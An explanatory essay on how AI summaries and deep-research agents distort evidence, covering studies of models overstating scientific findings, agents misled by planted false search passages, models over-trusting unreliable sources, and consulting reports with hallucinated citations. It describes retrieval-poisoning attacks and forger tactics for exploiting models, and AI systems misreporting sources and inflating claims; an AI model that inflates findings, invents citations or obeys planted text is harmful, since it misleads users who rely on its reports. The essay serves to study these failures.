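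Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers asked for accurate summaries, 93 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries contained one. Most of the models given this request did worse than they had with a simple request for a summary. DeepSeek's total rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

These numbers measure how often summaries were broader than the originals, not how often they were wrong. If a treatment works in a large and varied trial, it is reasonable to write that it works. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions. They argue that a user who asks for a summary should get the original's scope even if a broader conclusion is justified.

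They also don't explain why models broaden conclusions. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers one possible reason, which is that models interpret statements such as "magnesium improves sleep" more broadly than the scientists who write them may intend.

More recent models still change how certain a claim sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had models rewrite 397 scientific findings as newspaper reports and used GPT-5.4 mini to compare the certainty of each finding with its rewrite. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of cases and raised it in 31.7%. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1% and raised it in 15.1%, so it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. Real news stories about the same findings differed in certainty from the papers in 23.9% of cases, though journalists had more context and weren't doing quite the same task.

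Small shifts in certainty are hard to judge, and the people who checked the method often disagreed with one another. But some shifts matter, as when a radiology report listed chronic lung disease among several possible explanations for a feature on an X-ray, and a small open model presented it as the definite explanation.

Deep-research tools may condense a finding several times before it reaches the user. When Belem and colleagues had models repeatedly paraphrase their own output, most of the change in scientific findings happened in the first round. In radiology reports, the change accumulated over successive rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five.

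An instruction to preserve certainty, added to two more general ones, reduced the average rate of changes in certainty in the newspaper task from 64.3% to 41.9% and made increases and decreases about equally common. That is a better result than the general request for accuracy achieved in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, but claims that sound too weak can also mislead readers. Singha Roy and colleagues found that most of Gemini Deep Research's conclusions were materially overstated, which suggests that the problem also affects finished reports.

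### Plain news style was the most persuasive

Tone affects which claims research agents judge to be true, as well as what they write. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, had five agents judge whether 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset were true or false. Each search returned ten passages, and the researchers replaced one, three or five of them with false ones. They also varied the style of the false passages. "Professor" passages were formal and full of citations, "Wire" passages were neutral like a news agency's reports, and "Rumor" passages were informal and hedged.

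The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were wrong, leaving out cases where the agent declined to give one.

| Search results | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false passages | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 14.7 | 7.9 |
| 1 of 10 false | 37.3 | 29.3 | 33.3 | 71.1 | 34.7 | 40.2 |
| 3 of 10 false | 54.7 | 43.3 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
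| 5 of 10 false | 58.0 | 36.2 | 55.3 | 76.2 | 66.2 | 57.9 |
| Professor style | 46.7 | 26.7 | 37.3 | 66.3 | 44.0 | 42.4 |
| Wire style | 58.7 | 40.7 | 51.3 | 71.4 | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| Rumor style | 38.7 | 21.5 | 37.3 | 56.9 | 36.7 | 36.9 |

One false passage in ten raised the overall error rate from 7.9% to 40.2%. Without Qwen, the 40.2% would be about 34%. Going from three false passages to five made little difference overall, as was true of extra planted documents in the MisKnow-Agent experiment. The agents couldn't look elsewhere for evidence, so a tool with access to the whole web might recover from some of these errors.

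Five newer models did somewhat better. With half the passages false, they were wrong 42.5% of the time on average, from 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Zhan and colleagues didn't repeat the style tests on these models.

The neutral style misled each of the five original agents more than any other style did. One claim, which the dataset labels false, was that New Zealand's 2020 abortion law allows "controversial" methods. The planted passage stated that the law had removed abortion from the Crimes Act and didn't prohibit particular procedures. GPT-4o answered "true" with high confidence. The part about the Crimes Act is accurate, which makes the rest more credible.

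Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has made agents suspicious of overtly persuasive writing but not of neutral statements. They didn't test this, and a simpler possible explanation is that news-style passages state the false claim plainly, while rumors express doubt about it and academic passages surround it with other material. The MisKnow-Agent team found that fake papers were more persuasive than fake news articles, but the fake papers were also much longer. Either way, treating a neutral tone as suspicious wouldn't protect a tool, because careful reporters write that way too.

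### Do agents penalize careful hedging?

Zhan and colleagues also presented claims in pairs that differed only in how confident they sounded, such as "results suggest" versus "results prove". The agents' error rate on true claims was 14.5% with hedged wording and 6.8% with confident wording. On false claims, it was 43.1% with hedged wording and 45.7% with confident wording. The team calls this the "Punishment of Honesty" and concludes that agents systematically penalize scientific caution. It warns that an attacker could suppress a true claim by hedging it.

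There are too few data to support that conclusion. The percentages work out to about 10 errors in 69 answers for hedged true claims and 5 in 73 for confident ones. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. They probably weren't independent, because the agents seem to have judged the same 15 or so true claims, and one confusing claim could have misled several of them. The team used a statistical test for matched pairs, which could be more sensitive, but didn't report a p-value.

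The difference is also hardly systematic, since two agents account for all of it. Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3 together made eight errors on hedged true claims and two on confident ones, while the other three agents together made two errors on hedged claims and three on confident ones.

Even if the effect is real, it may be partly reasonable, because a reader should have less confidence in a claim when its source is less sure. With hedged wording, DeepSeek's error rate was 20 points higher on true claims and 20 points lower on false ones, which is the pattern we would expect if it believed hedged claims less. The rumor passages were also hedged, and they misled agents least. An agent does make a mistake, however, if it calls a claim false instead of uncertain because the source says "results suggest."

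*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that models grading answers, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. So an agent may well undervalue careful sources, but Zhan and colleagues haven't shown that hedging doubles its errors.

### How slant gets into secondary sources

A research tool often gets its information about a study from a press release, news story or blog post. These are usually free to read, while the paper may be behind a paywall, and they tend to state the conclusion in words close to the user's question. If the writer exaggerated, the tool can quote the page accurately and still mislead the user.

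Exaggeration often starts before journalists are involved. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. Many of the exaggerations were already in the press releases, which scientists approve, as noted in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016).

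Publicity about overstated causal claims may have made them less common. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, the share of press releases that presented correlation as causation fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, though the samples were small. Overstatement in press releases was still strongly associated with overstatement in the news.

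Coverage of Peters and Chin-Yee's own study is an example of misleading commentary. They found that up to 73% of summaries drew broader conclusions than the originals. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, changed this to "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* went further, reporting that models were becoming less "intelligent" with each new version, but ChatGPT-4.5 broadened conclusions less than half as often as ChatGPT-4o when given the same simple request.

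Live Science also reported that ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, based on 4,900 summaries. The comparison with people used only 600 of those summaries, and none were by Llama. The "five times" comes from an odds ratio of 4.85, which doesn't mean five times as likely. If 40% of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean about 76% of the models' summaries did, or roughly twice as many. This last mistake is also in the paper's abstract, so a tool that went back to the abstract would repeat it.

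Reading more coverage of a study won't necessarily correct a misleading first account. *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention* found spin in 88% of 130 health stories highlighted by Google News.

### What going to the primary source fixes

Reading the paper itself avoids any exaggeration that a press office or journalist added, and reading beyond the abstract helps too. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026), a model rated how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of articles from eight journals. In six of the journals, the discussion was the most cautious section. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. Thelwall used one model and didn't compare its ratings with people's, but the result suggests that a tool limited to abstracts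 by paywalls will often get the most confident version of a finding.

The full paper can also contain the researchers' spin. If they never mention that they changed their main outcome, a tool has to compare the paper with the plan they registered before the trial to detect the change. Ajdovec and colleagues tested small open models on one part of this job, deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome. Three models voting together were right 90% of the time. Answering "different" every time would have scored about 79%, because most of the pairs didn't match.

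Access to the paper also doesn't stop the model from exaggerating when it writes its report. The model-written summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied made broader claims than the original texts, even though the models were given those texts. The human-written summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a secondary source for doctors, didn't differ significantly from the articles in how broad their claims were.

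Sometimes a secondary source is more reliable than the original paper. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* describes a study that compared published trials of antidepressants for anxiety with reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 16 trials without positive results, three were written up with spin in journal articles, although the agency's reviewers had judged them questionable or negative. A tool that read only the journal articles would have missed those judgments.

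## Weighing sources by their reliability

When a journal article and a regulator's review disagree about the same trial, a reader has to decide how much to trust each one. Probability theory gives an exact answer in simple cases, so researchers can compare how much a language model's answer shifts toward a source's claim with how much it should have shifted.

### What one source's word is worth

Suppose the magnesium reader wants to know which of four compounds a large trial tested. She has no idea, so she gives each a 25% chance. A health website names magnesium citrate. The site is right on such questions 70% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the three wrong compounds.

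If citrate is the right answer, the site has a 70% chance of naming it. If another compound is right, the site has a 10% chance of naming citrate, because its errors are split evenly among three wrong answers. The site is therefore seven times as likely to name citrate if citrate is right, so when it does, the reader should multiply her odds on citrate by seven. This raises them from 1:3 to 7:3, or a probability of 70%.

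The same reasoning works for any question with *k* possible answers and a source that is right with probability *r*, as long as its errors fall evenly on the wrong answers. Its word multiplies the odds on the answer it names by:

*r*(*k* − 1) ÷ (1 − *r*)

With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing. Its multiplier is one, so its answer should not change the probability of any option. If the source is right less than 25% of the time, its multiplier is below one, and its answer is evidence against that option. A source that is always wrong is useful because its answer rules out an option.

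The reader's 70% matches the site's accuracy only because she started with no opinion. If she had started with good reasons to give citrate only a 5% chance, the site's claim would have raised that to 27%.

Suppose a second site, just as accurate, also names citrate. If it found the answer independently, the reader multiplies her odds by seven again and reaches 94%, but if it copied the first site, she should stay at 70%. Often she can't tell which happened. If she thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of copying, the agreement should take her to 78%. That is closer to 70% than to 94% because copies always agree and independent sites sometimes don't. Sites that never saw each other may still not be independent, for example if both relied on the same mistaken press release.

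In the single-site example, suppose a critic writes that the site only guesses. If the critic is right, citrate has a 25% chance, and if the critic is wrong, it has a 70% chance. A reader who finds the two cases equally likely should settle on 47.5%. The criticism is undercutting evidence, so even complete trust in the critic would only return her to the 25% she started with.

If an independent second site also names citrate, her confidence should rise to 86%. She should also take the critic less seriously, because the chance that the first site was guessing falls from 50% to 32%. A guess would probably not have matched the second site's answer.

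The arithmetic gives experimenters something definite to test, even though real questions rarely have a fixed list of answers and websites don't publish their accuracy.

### A professor, a dog and a predictor that is never right

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice exam questions, with and without a line saying that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a particular answer was right. Each model answered each question 200 to 500 times per condition, so the team could measure how much the line changed its choices.

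As the rule requires, a given source multiplied the odds on its answer by roughly the same amount, on average, whether the model had started out doubtful or fairly confident. But the multipliers were far too large. The dog's opinion typically multiplied the odds by about 11 for Qwen 3.5 2B, which wrote in one run, "I must trust the Dog's intuition," and by about 8 for Gemma 4 E2B. By the formula, those multipliers would be right for sources that were correct 79% and 73% of the time, respectively.

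This is partly excusable, because someone who writes that her dog thinks the answer is C may be jokingly giving her own opinion, which could be worth something. That excuse doesn't apply to a second test, in which the prompt described an independent predictor, stated how often it was right, and gave its prediction. For each question, the prediction stayed the same and only the stated accuracy changed.

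| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Correct multiplier | Gemma chose the predicted answer | Qwen chose the predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction given | – | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | 0 | 73% | 79% |
| 5% | 0.16 | 71% | 84% |
| 25% | 1 | 72% | 85% |
| 75% | 9 | 73% | 90% |
| 95% | 57 | 75% | 94% |
| 100% | No limit | 78% | 96% |

A model should never choose the answer of a predictor that is always wrong. Gemma chose the predictor's answer 73% of the time when the predictor was described as always wrong, and only 78% of the time when it was described as always right. Qwen responded more to the stated accuracy, but it also shifted strongly toward the answers of a predictor described as always wrong.

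Both models can move away from an answer: they chose C less often when the prompt stated that a professor thought the answer was *not* C. But they seem to miss the extra step of working out that the answer isn't C when a predictor that is never right picks C.

Warnings reduced the effect, but not enough. The multiplier was still a little over 1.5 in both models when the suggestion came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The models rejected the suggestion because of its source in some runs, but in others they treated it as an order, though it only stated somebody's opinion. When a model does this, an ordinary misleading document can work much like a prompt injection.

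The test most relevant to research tools put the suggestion on a mock page from a question-and-answer site. Gemma's multiplier for the dog rose from about 7 to 24 when the dog's opinion appeared there, but Qwen showed no such increase. Adding a line that warned Gemma the page was untrusted lowered the multiplier to about 5.

Guo and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for going along with suggestions. When they rewarded a tiny model equally for following an informative source and a useless one, it learned to move toward both. This kind of training could therefore produce the habit, but the team couldn't check whether it did in Qwen or Gemma because they had no access to those models' training records.

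All three models have between two and four billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial research tools. The team needed hundreds of answers per question, which would have been very expensive with large models. It ran the test of stated accuracy only on Qwen and Gemma.

### Good records and independent reports

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They wrote 500 fictional cases. In one, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two track records and changed nothing else.

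With only two options, the first observer's report has a multiplier of seven and the second's has a multiplier of one. If nothing else separates them, a model should always side with the observer who has the better record and change sides after the swap, which would be an effect of 100 percentage points.

The researchers also distinguished three things that can look like corroboration. The same report can appear twice, or a second person can pass it on without having seen anything, but only the third, a second report from a separate observation, adds evidence.

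The last four columns show how far each change shifted a model's choices, in percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Swapping the records | Repeating a report | Adding a messenger | Separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
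| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

All six models could nearly always identify the better record when asked, but only GPT-6 Sol always acted on it. GPT-5.4 barely used the records but handled corroboration almost perfectly. It ignored repeats and messengers, and responded strongly to a separate observation. Claude Opus 4.7 shifted by 17 points because the same report appeared twice, while GPT-6 Sol shifted by 23 points in the opposite direction, as if repetition were suspicious. A copy by itself should neither add to a claim nor count against it, although a wave of identical posts on the web can be a sign of manipulation.

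A model whose choices changed little when the records were swapped was not necessarily wrong. A trusted record from earlier in the day had placed the binder in one of the two cabinets, which might have been a reason to keep choosing the same one. The researchers therefore didn't mark these choices as right or wrong. Changing the order of the text shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, which is harder to justify. When a trusted record established where the binder was, every model in the table answered correctly at least 96% of the time.

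### Does a written ledger help?

Setting out the evidence might help a model that can identify which source has the better record but doesn't use that information. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three Qwen models. Before the final question, they inserted irrelevant text of similar length, a plain restatement of the relevant facts, a ledger of the same facts organized by source, or the ledger plus a general rule. The rule was to consider each source's record and not to treat repeated reports of the same evidence as independent support.

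Swapping the records shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 1 point with the original prompt, 26 with the restatement, 25 with the ledger, and 64 with the ledger and the rule. For Qwen3.6-27B, the shifts were 5, 14, 18 and 65 points. Repeating the facts therefore increased the effect of the records on both models, and adding an instruction on how to use the facts increased it much more. The ledger's tidy layout made little difference. The choices of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B shifted by less than 1 point with every prompt.

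The ledger seemed to help more with independence, but mostly by reversing a loss caused by the plain restatement. The restatement lowered the effect of a separate observation by about 14 points in the two larger models, and the ledger raised it by about ten points compared with the restatement. Adding the rule raised the effect 14 and 16 points above its original level, but the irrelevant text also raised it, by 6 and 14 points. With the rule, Qwen3.5-27B also counted repetition against a claim, by 17 points.

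A deep-research tool could keep such a record, but it would have to find the information itself. In the experiment, the researchers supplied exact track records and stated which reports shared an origin. On the web, sites often copy press releases without attribution, and hardly any pages list how often their author has been right.

### Misjudging a source or ignoring a correct judgment

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) made models rely on what they already knew about real news sites. In their test, Learn2Discern, they ask a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Haiti in 1984. After it answers, they tell it that a named site gives a particular figure and ask what it thinks now. The figure is either correct or a third, half, double or triple the correct value.

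The team used 132 news sites, with reliability scores that combined several published sets of ratings. It paired sites with figures at random, so a reputable site was as likely as a fringe one to be given a false figure. This let the team measure the effect of the site's name separately from that of the figure.

The site's name had almost no effect on the 13 models' answers. When two sites gave the same figure for the same question, the models moved further toward it for the more reliable site in 51% to 52% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, though both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models were better at rejecting false figures but no better at distinguishing between sites. When a site contradicted a correct first answer, GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

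Reliability may have a weak effect because models judge sites poorly, or because they judge them well but don't use those judgments. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site before giving their second answer. The ratings were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The distance the models' answers moved had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so they only partly used those ratings.

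The second figure may overstate how much the models neglected reliability. Even a perfect reasoner wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because how far it should update also depends on how sure it was at the start and how plausible the new figure is. But the experiment with the observers' records showed the same neglect more clearly, since the models identified the better record almost every time and then ignored it.

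A tool that misjudges sites needs better information about them, such as a set of ratings, but that information won't help a tool that doesn't act on its judgments. Asking the models to rate a source first raised the correlation between how far their answers moved and the published scores from about 0.03 to 0.09, which is still very low. Another prompt told the models to weigh new information in proportion to the source's reliability, as Bayes' rule requires. This made them respond better to reliability, but they also abandoned more correct answers.

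### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Philosophers discuss many of these problems under the name *higher-order evidence*. According to *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, Thomas Kelly introduced that label, and Richard Feldman wrote in 2005 of "second-order" evidence. Both terms became common in debates about what someone should do when they learn that an equally competent person disagrees with them.

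The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a standard example of a pilot at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair reasoning without the person noticing. She calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport, then learns that she may be short of oxygen. Her oxygen supply doesn't affect her fuel, and her calculation may be perfect, but she now has a reason to doubt that she did it properly.

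The faulty wristbands made a sleep trial's result useless to everyone, but here the doubt is only about the pilot's reasoning. The fuel readings are still good evidence, and a colleague on the ground could safely use them to do the same calculation.

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes evidence that a person's reasoning may be impaired from ordinary new evidence. New weather data may make someone less confident of sunshine without suggesting that she reasoned badly from the old data. She has reason to doubt that reasoning if she learns that she is exhausted or has taken a drug that impairs her thinking. Christensen argues that such evidence of impairment can force a person to violate some ideal of rationality. If she drops her conclusion, she stops believing what her data in fact support, and if she keeps it, she ignores a good reason to doubt herself.

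Feldman answered that people should respect their evidence, meaning they should believe a claim only if they have reason to think their evidence supports it. On that view, the pilot should give up her conclusion even if her arithmetic was correct.

Courts have long used cross-examination to raise doubts of this kind. DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) argue that its main goal is to defeat a witness's testimony with higher-order evidence. If a lawyer gets a witness to admit that it was dark, the jury has less reason to rely on the identification, even though the admission doesn't show who committed the crime.

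Someone who uses a deep-research tool can have reason to doubt both its sources and its account of them. She may learn that a cited website publishes guesses, and she may also know that the tool tends to overstate medical findings. Better websites would help only with the first problem.

### Can an agent reasonably overrule its own doubts?

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (November 2026), Agolli asks what an AI agent should do when it judges that one of its conclusions is unjustified. An agent is *epistemically akratic* if it believes something while also believing that it isn't justified in doing so. In Agolli's main example, an agent reasons soundly that a piece of software has a security flaw. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but can't point to an error. The agent accepts the warning but still believes the flaw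 exists.

Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should drop the conclusion. Some hold that the warning removes the agent's justification for it. Others think the agent should drop its self-criticism instead, because the misleading warning shouldn't have persuaded it. A third group thinks the agent can reasonably keep both, because the code supports the conclusion and the reviewer's record supports the self-criticism.

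There is also a practical argument for dropping the conclusion. If warnings are usually right and the agent can't tell which ones are wrong, it will do better on the whole by heeding them all. Agolli replies that an AI agent might be able to tell the right warnings from the wrong ones even if it can't report the difference. The process that decides whether to keep a conclusion could respond to internal signs of sound reasoning that the agent can't use when it assesses itself.

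He illustrates this with 1,000 conclusions that have each received a warning. The warning is right about 900, which are unsound, and wrong about 100, which are sound. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and dropping a conclusion scores nothing. An agent that drops everything scores 0, and one that keeps everything scores −800. If an internal signal appears for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones, an agent that keeps only the conclusions with the signal keeps 95 sound ones and 45 unsound ones, and scores 50.

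The agent's self-assessment uses a different clue and is correct in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But it rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of those 101 are sound, so it is right in only 44% of the cases where it would overrule the agent. If the agent followed it, the score would fall from 50 to 37.

The argument is valid, but the result depends heavily on numbers that Agolli made up. Following the signal is better than obeying the warnings only if the signal is more than nine times as likely to appear for sound conclusions as for unsound ones. In the example, it is 19 times as likely. If it appeared for 80% of sound conclusions and 10% of unsound ones, the agent would score −10 by following it.

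Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown a current model has such a signal. He cites research in which a program that read a model's internal states detected its errors better than the model did when asked, scoring 0.85 against 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that models contain information they can't report, but it doesn't show that they use it to decide which warnings to ignore.

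Existing experiments offer more examples of the opposite problem, in which a model fails to apply a correct judgment. In the MisKnow-Agent tests, models that could recognize a chemistry setting as fabricated recommended it anyway. Agolli allows for this problem, describing an auditing agent that correctly criticizes an unsupported claim about a double payment but still keeps it. He also warns that conflicting answers to two different prompts aren't enough to show that a model holds conflicting beliefs.

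He proposes that an objection should lead the agent to check a conclusion, but that the agent should delete it automatically only if there is evidence that such deletions improve results. Of the kept conclusions in the example, 38 of the 39 that passed the self-assessment were sound, compared with 57 of the 101 that failed it. Those that failed are therefore worth checking before the agent reports them. A deep-research tool could follow the same policy by looking for further evidence on a disputed claim and telling the user about any remaining doubt.

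### Where the checking stops

All these calculations start from an estimate of how reliable a source is, and that estimate needs a basis too. The magnesium reader might trust a website because a ratings company rated it highly, and trust the company because a newspaper praised it. Each judgment depends on another source whose reliability is also open to question, a chain that philosophers call a regress.

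In principle, she can still reach a definite estimate when each critic is challenged by another. The critic who accused the website of guessing moved her from 70% to 47.5%. Suppose a second critic replies that the first had no basis for the accusation, and she again gives this even odds. She should move halfway back, to about 59%. A third critic who attacks the second takes her to about 53%. Each step is half the size of the one before, and an endless series would bring her to 55%, so she can stop after a few rounds and still be close to that figure.

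This works because she gives each critic only moderate trust. If a reader fully believed whoever spoke last, their estimate would swing between 25% and 70% for as long as people kept replying. The MisKnow-Agent systems behaved much like that reader, since they usually adopted the false conclusion when the planted documents arrived last.

In practice, people and models stop the regress at something they accept without a further source. The best stopping point is a direct check against the facts, such as Goldman's example of seeing whether a predicted eclipse occurs. Agolli distinguishes this from *bootstrapping*, which is defending a method by appealing to the results in dispute. A reader who trusts a website because its articles agree with one another is bootstrapping. She could avoid this by comparing the site's past claims with what actually happened.

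But a track record covers only the kinds of claim that someone has checked. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models the records of two forecasters in a fictional village. One had predicted the river's level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Five of the six models also trusted the better forecaster more on hidden natural causes, such as whether goat pens had caused a summer fever, but they gave almost no extra trust to that forecaster's claims about spirits.

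A source's accurate predictions about rivers are weak evidence that it knows about fevers, so the models may have generalized too far from its record. A forger could exploit this by first publishing accurate pages on easily checked subjects, such as sports results or the weather, and then using the resulting reputation to support one false medical claim.

Checking facts takes time, so tools often rely on a label instead, such as a publisher's name, a government web address or a company's list of approved sites. In the binder cases, the chain of checks ended at a record that the prompt called trusted, and the better models almost always followed it. That was correct in the experiment because the record was trustworthy. On the web, a forger can write the same words on a page or borrow a respected name, as the MisKnow-Agent team did with its invented "MIT Quantum Simulation Center". Forgers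 gain more from copying such labels when models follow them consistently, so a tool should take them from a source that the page's author can't edit.

Popularity is an even weaker basis for judging a source. If models give a well-known site more weight than a reliable one, as Ashkinaze and colleagues found, a forger will prefer to post on a popular site that accepts contributions from strangers. Agreement among sources is also easy to fake, because one person can publish the same claim under several names. Two independent websites that agree would justify 94% confidence in the claim, but if one forger wrote both, the right figure is 70%, or 25% if the forger is no more reliable than a guess.

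An adversary can also discredit a good source. If the magnesium reader sees an accusation that her source was guessing, and gives it only a 10% chance of being true, her confidence in citrate still falls from 70% to 65.5%. The false article in the Synthetic Web experiment used this tactic with its story about an outdated draft. A tool that takes criticism of its sources into account therefore has to check the critics too, or anyone with a plausible accusation can lower its confidence in a good source.

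## The KPMG report and other published errors: who checked

In June 2026, the consulting firm KPMG took down a report on AI after outsiders found that it credited companies with AI systems they didn't have. The report had been online for more than seven months.

The report, *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, described how companies around the world use AI agents to serve customers. Its 45 citations all supported case studies from particular countries. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that five of the 45 cited real sources accurately. Another 28 seemed to match a real source but had a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to trace.

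Many of the case studies were also wrong. KPMG claimed that the Japanese railway JR East used AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, apparently citing a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. In the source for a case study about the telecom company KPN, the "agents" are people. The report also described an Emirates chatbot called Sara that could change passengers' flights, but Sara is a robot assistant that can't change flights.

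The *Financial Times* then contacted some of the organizations. UBS called the claims about its AI agents "factually incorrect" and Swiss Federal Railways called its case study "not accurate", according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*. Transport for London called its case study "misleading".

GPTZero sells the software it used to check the citations, so it benefits from finding many errors. It also counted paraphrased titles as faults, which is harsh when a reader could still find the page. But the denials from UBS and the railway don't depend on its software.

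False claims were a separate problem from faulty references. Of the 33 citations that GPTZero could match to a source, 12 supported KPMG's claim, seven partly supported it and 14 didn't. Six of the 16 citations that GPTZero labelled hallucinations led to a source that fully supported the claim, compared with only one of the five it accepted as real. The UBS case study had one of the other four accepted citations, so someone who checked only that the references existed would have approved the UBS claim.

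GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using AI agents, and that the tool added agents to stories that had none. That would explain the pattern, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. The case is therefore not evidence about deep-research tools in particular.

KPMG said it was reviewing how it came to publish the report. It also said it expects staff to follow its AI guidelines, which include human checks of content and sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. Those checks should have caught the errors, but KPMG did not say in its statement whether anyone had done them. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had already repeated the report's claims, and ChatGPT and Gemini had cited it.

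The other three "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, PwC and Deloitte, have had similar trouble. EY Canada withdrew a study of loyalty programs in which GPTZero judged 16 of 27 references to be hallucinated, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026). eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* describes four flagged reports from PwC Middle East. Freedom-of-information releases give a much fuller account of what went wrong at Deloitte.

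### The review that missed Deloitte's errors

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor he knew of, with a book outside her field. He told the Associated Press that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

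Deloitte explained the errors in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025). Just before submitting the report, its team had given AI tools a complete source list and draft citations, and asked for finished citations in the right style. The team had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. The tools were ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own system, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. By this account, the errors came from using ordinary chatbots for clerical work, not from a deep-research tool.

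A formatting tool may not explain all the errors. According to a journalist's enquiry, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the report cited an article on welfare automation to support a point about modular software design. The article argued against placing excessive conditions on welfare. A formatting tool could easily garble a title, but it would have to swap one source for another to cause this error.

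Deloitte wrote in the same letter that its staff were trained to check AI output against sources and had reviewed this output, correcting some errors but missing others. Six weeks later, its chief executive admitted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements could be true if the reviewers read the citations without looking up the sources.

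A second review, under Deloitte's chief risk officer, corrected the citations and the case summary but left every finding and recommendation unchanged. If the findings didn't depend on the faulty sources, those sources had done little except make the report look scholarly.

The department demanded its final payment back, and Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of the roughly A$440,000 contract, according to CFO Dive. The partner in charge is leaving the firm, according to HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*. But Rest of World's article on AI errors in government documents gives the refund as $290,000, which is roughly the value of the whole contract in US dollars.

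### More approvals, but no more checking

South Africa's draft AI policy listed 67 sources, at least six of them invented. The communications department wrote it, and Cabinet approved it on March 25 and again on April 1, 2026, according to explain.co.za's *Mzansi's draft AI policy is being reworked* (2026). The government published it on April 10. The news site News24 exposed the fake sources two weeks later, and the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy. Cabinet members presumably read the draft for its proposals and assumed that officials had checked the references.

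Academic peer review can fail in the same way. GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers presented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found invented citations in at least 53, according to Fortune (2026). The conference had assigned at least three reviewers to each paper, but extra reviewers don't help much if each assumes someone else will check the references.

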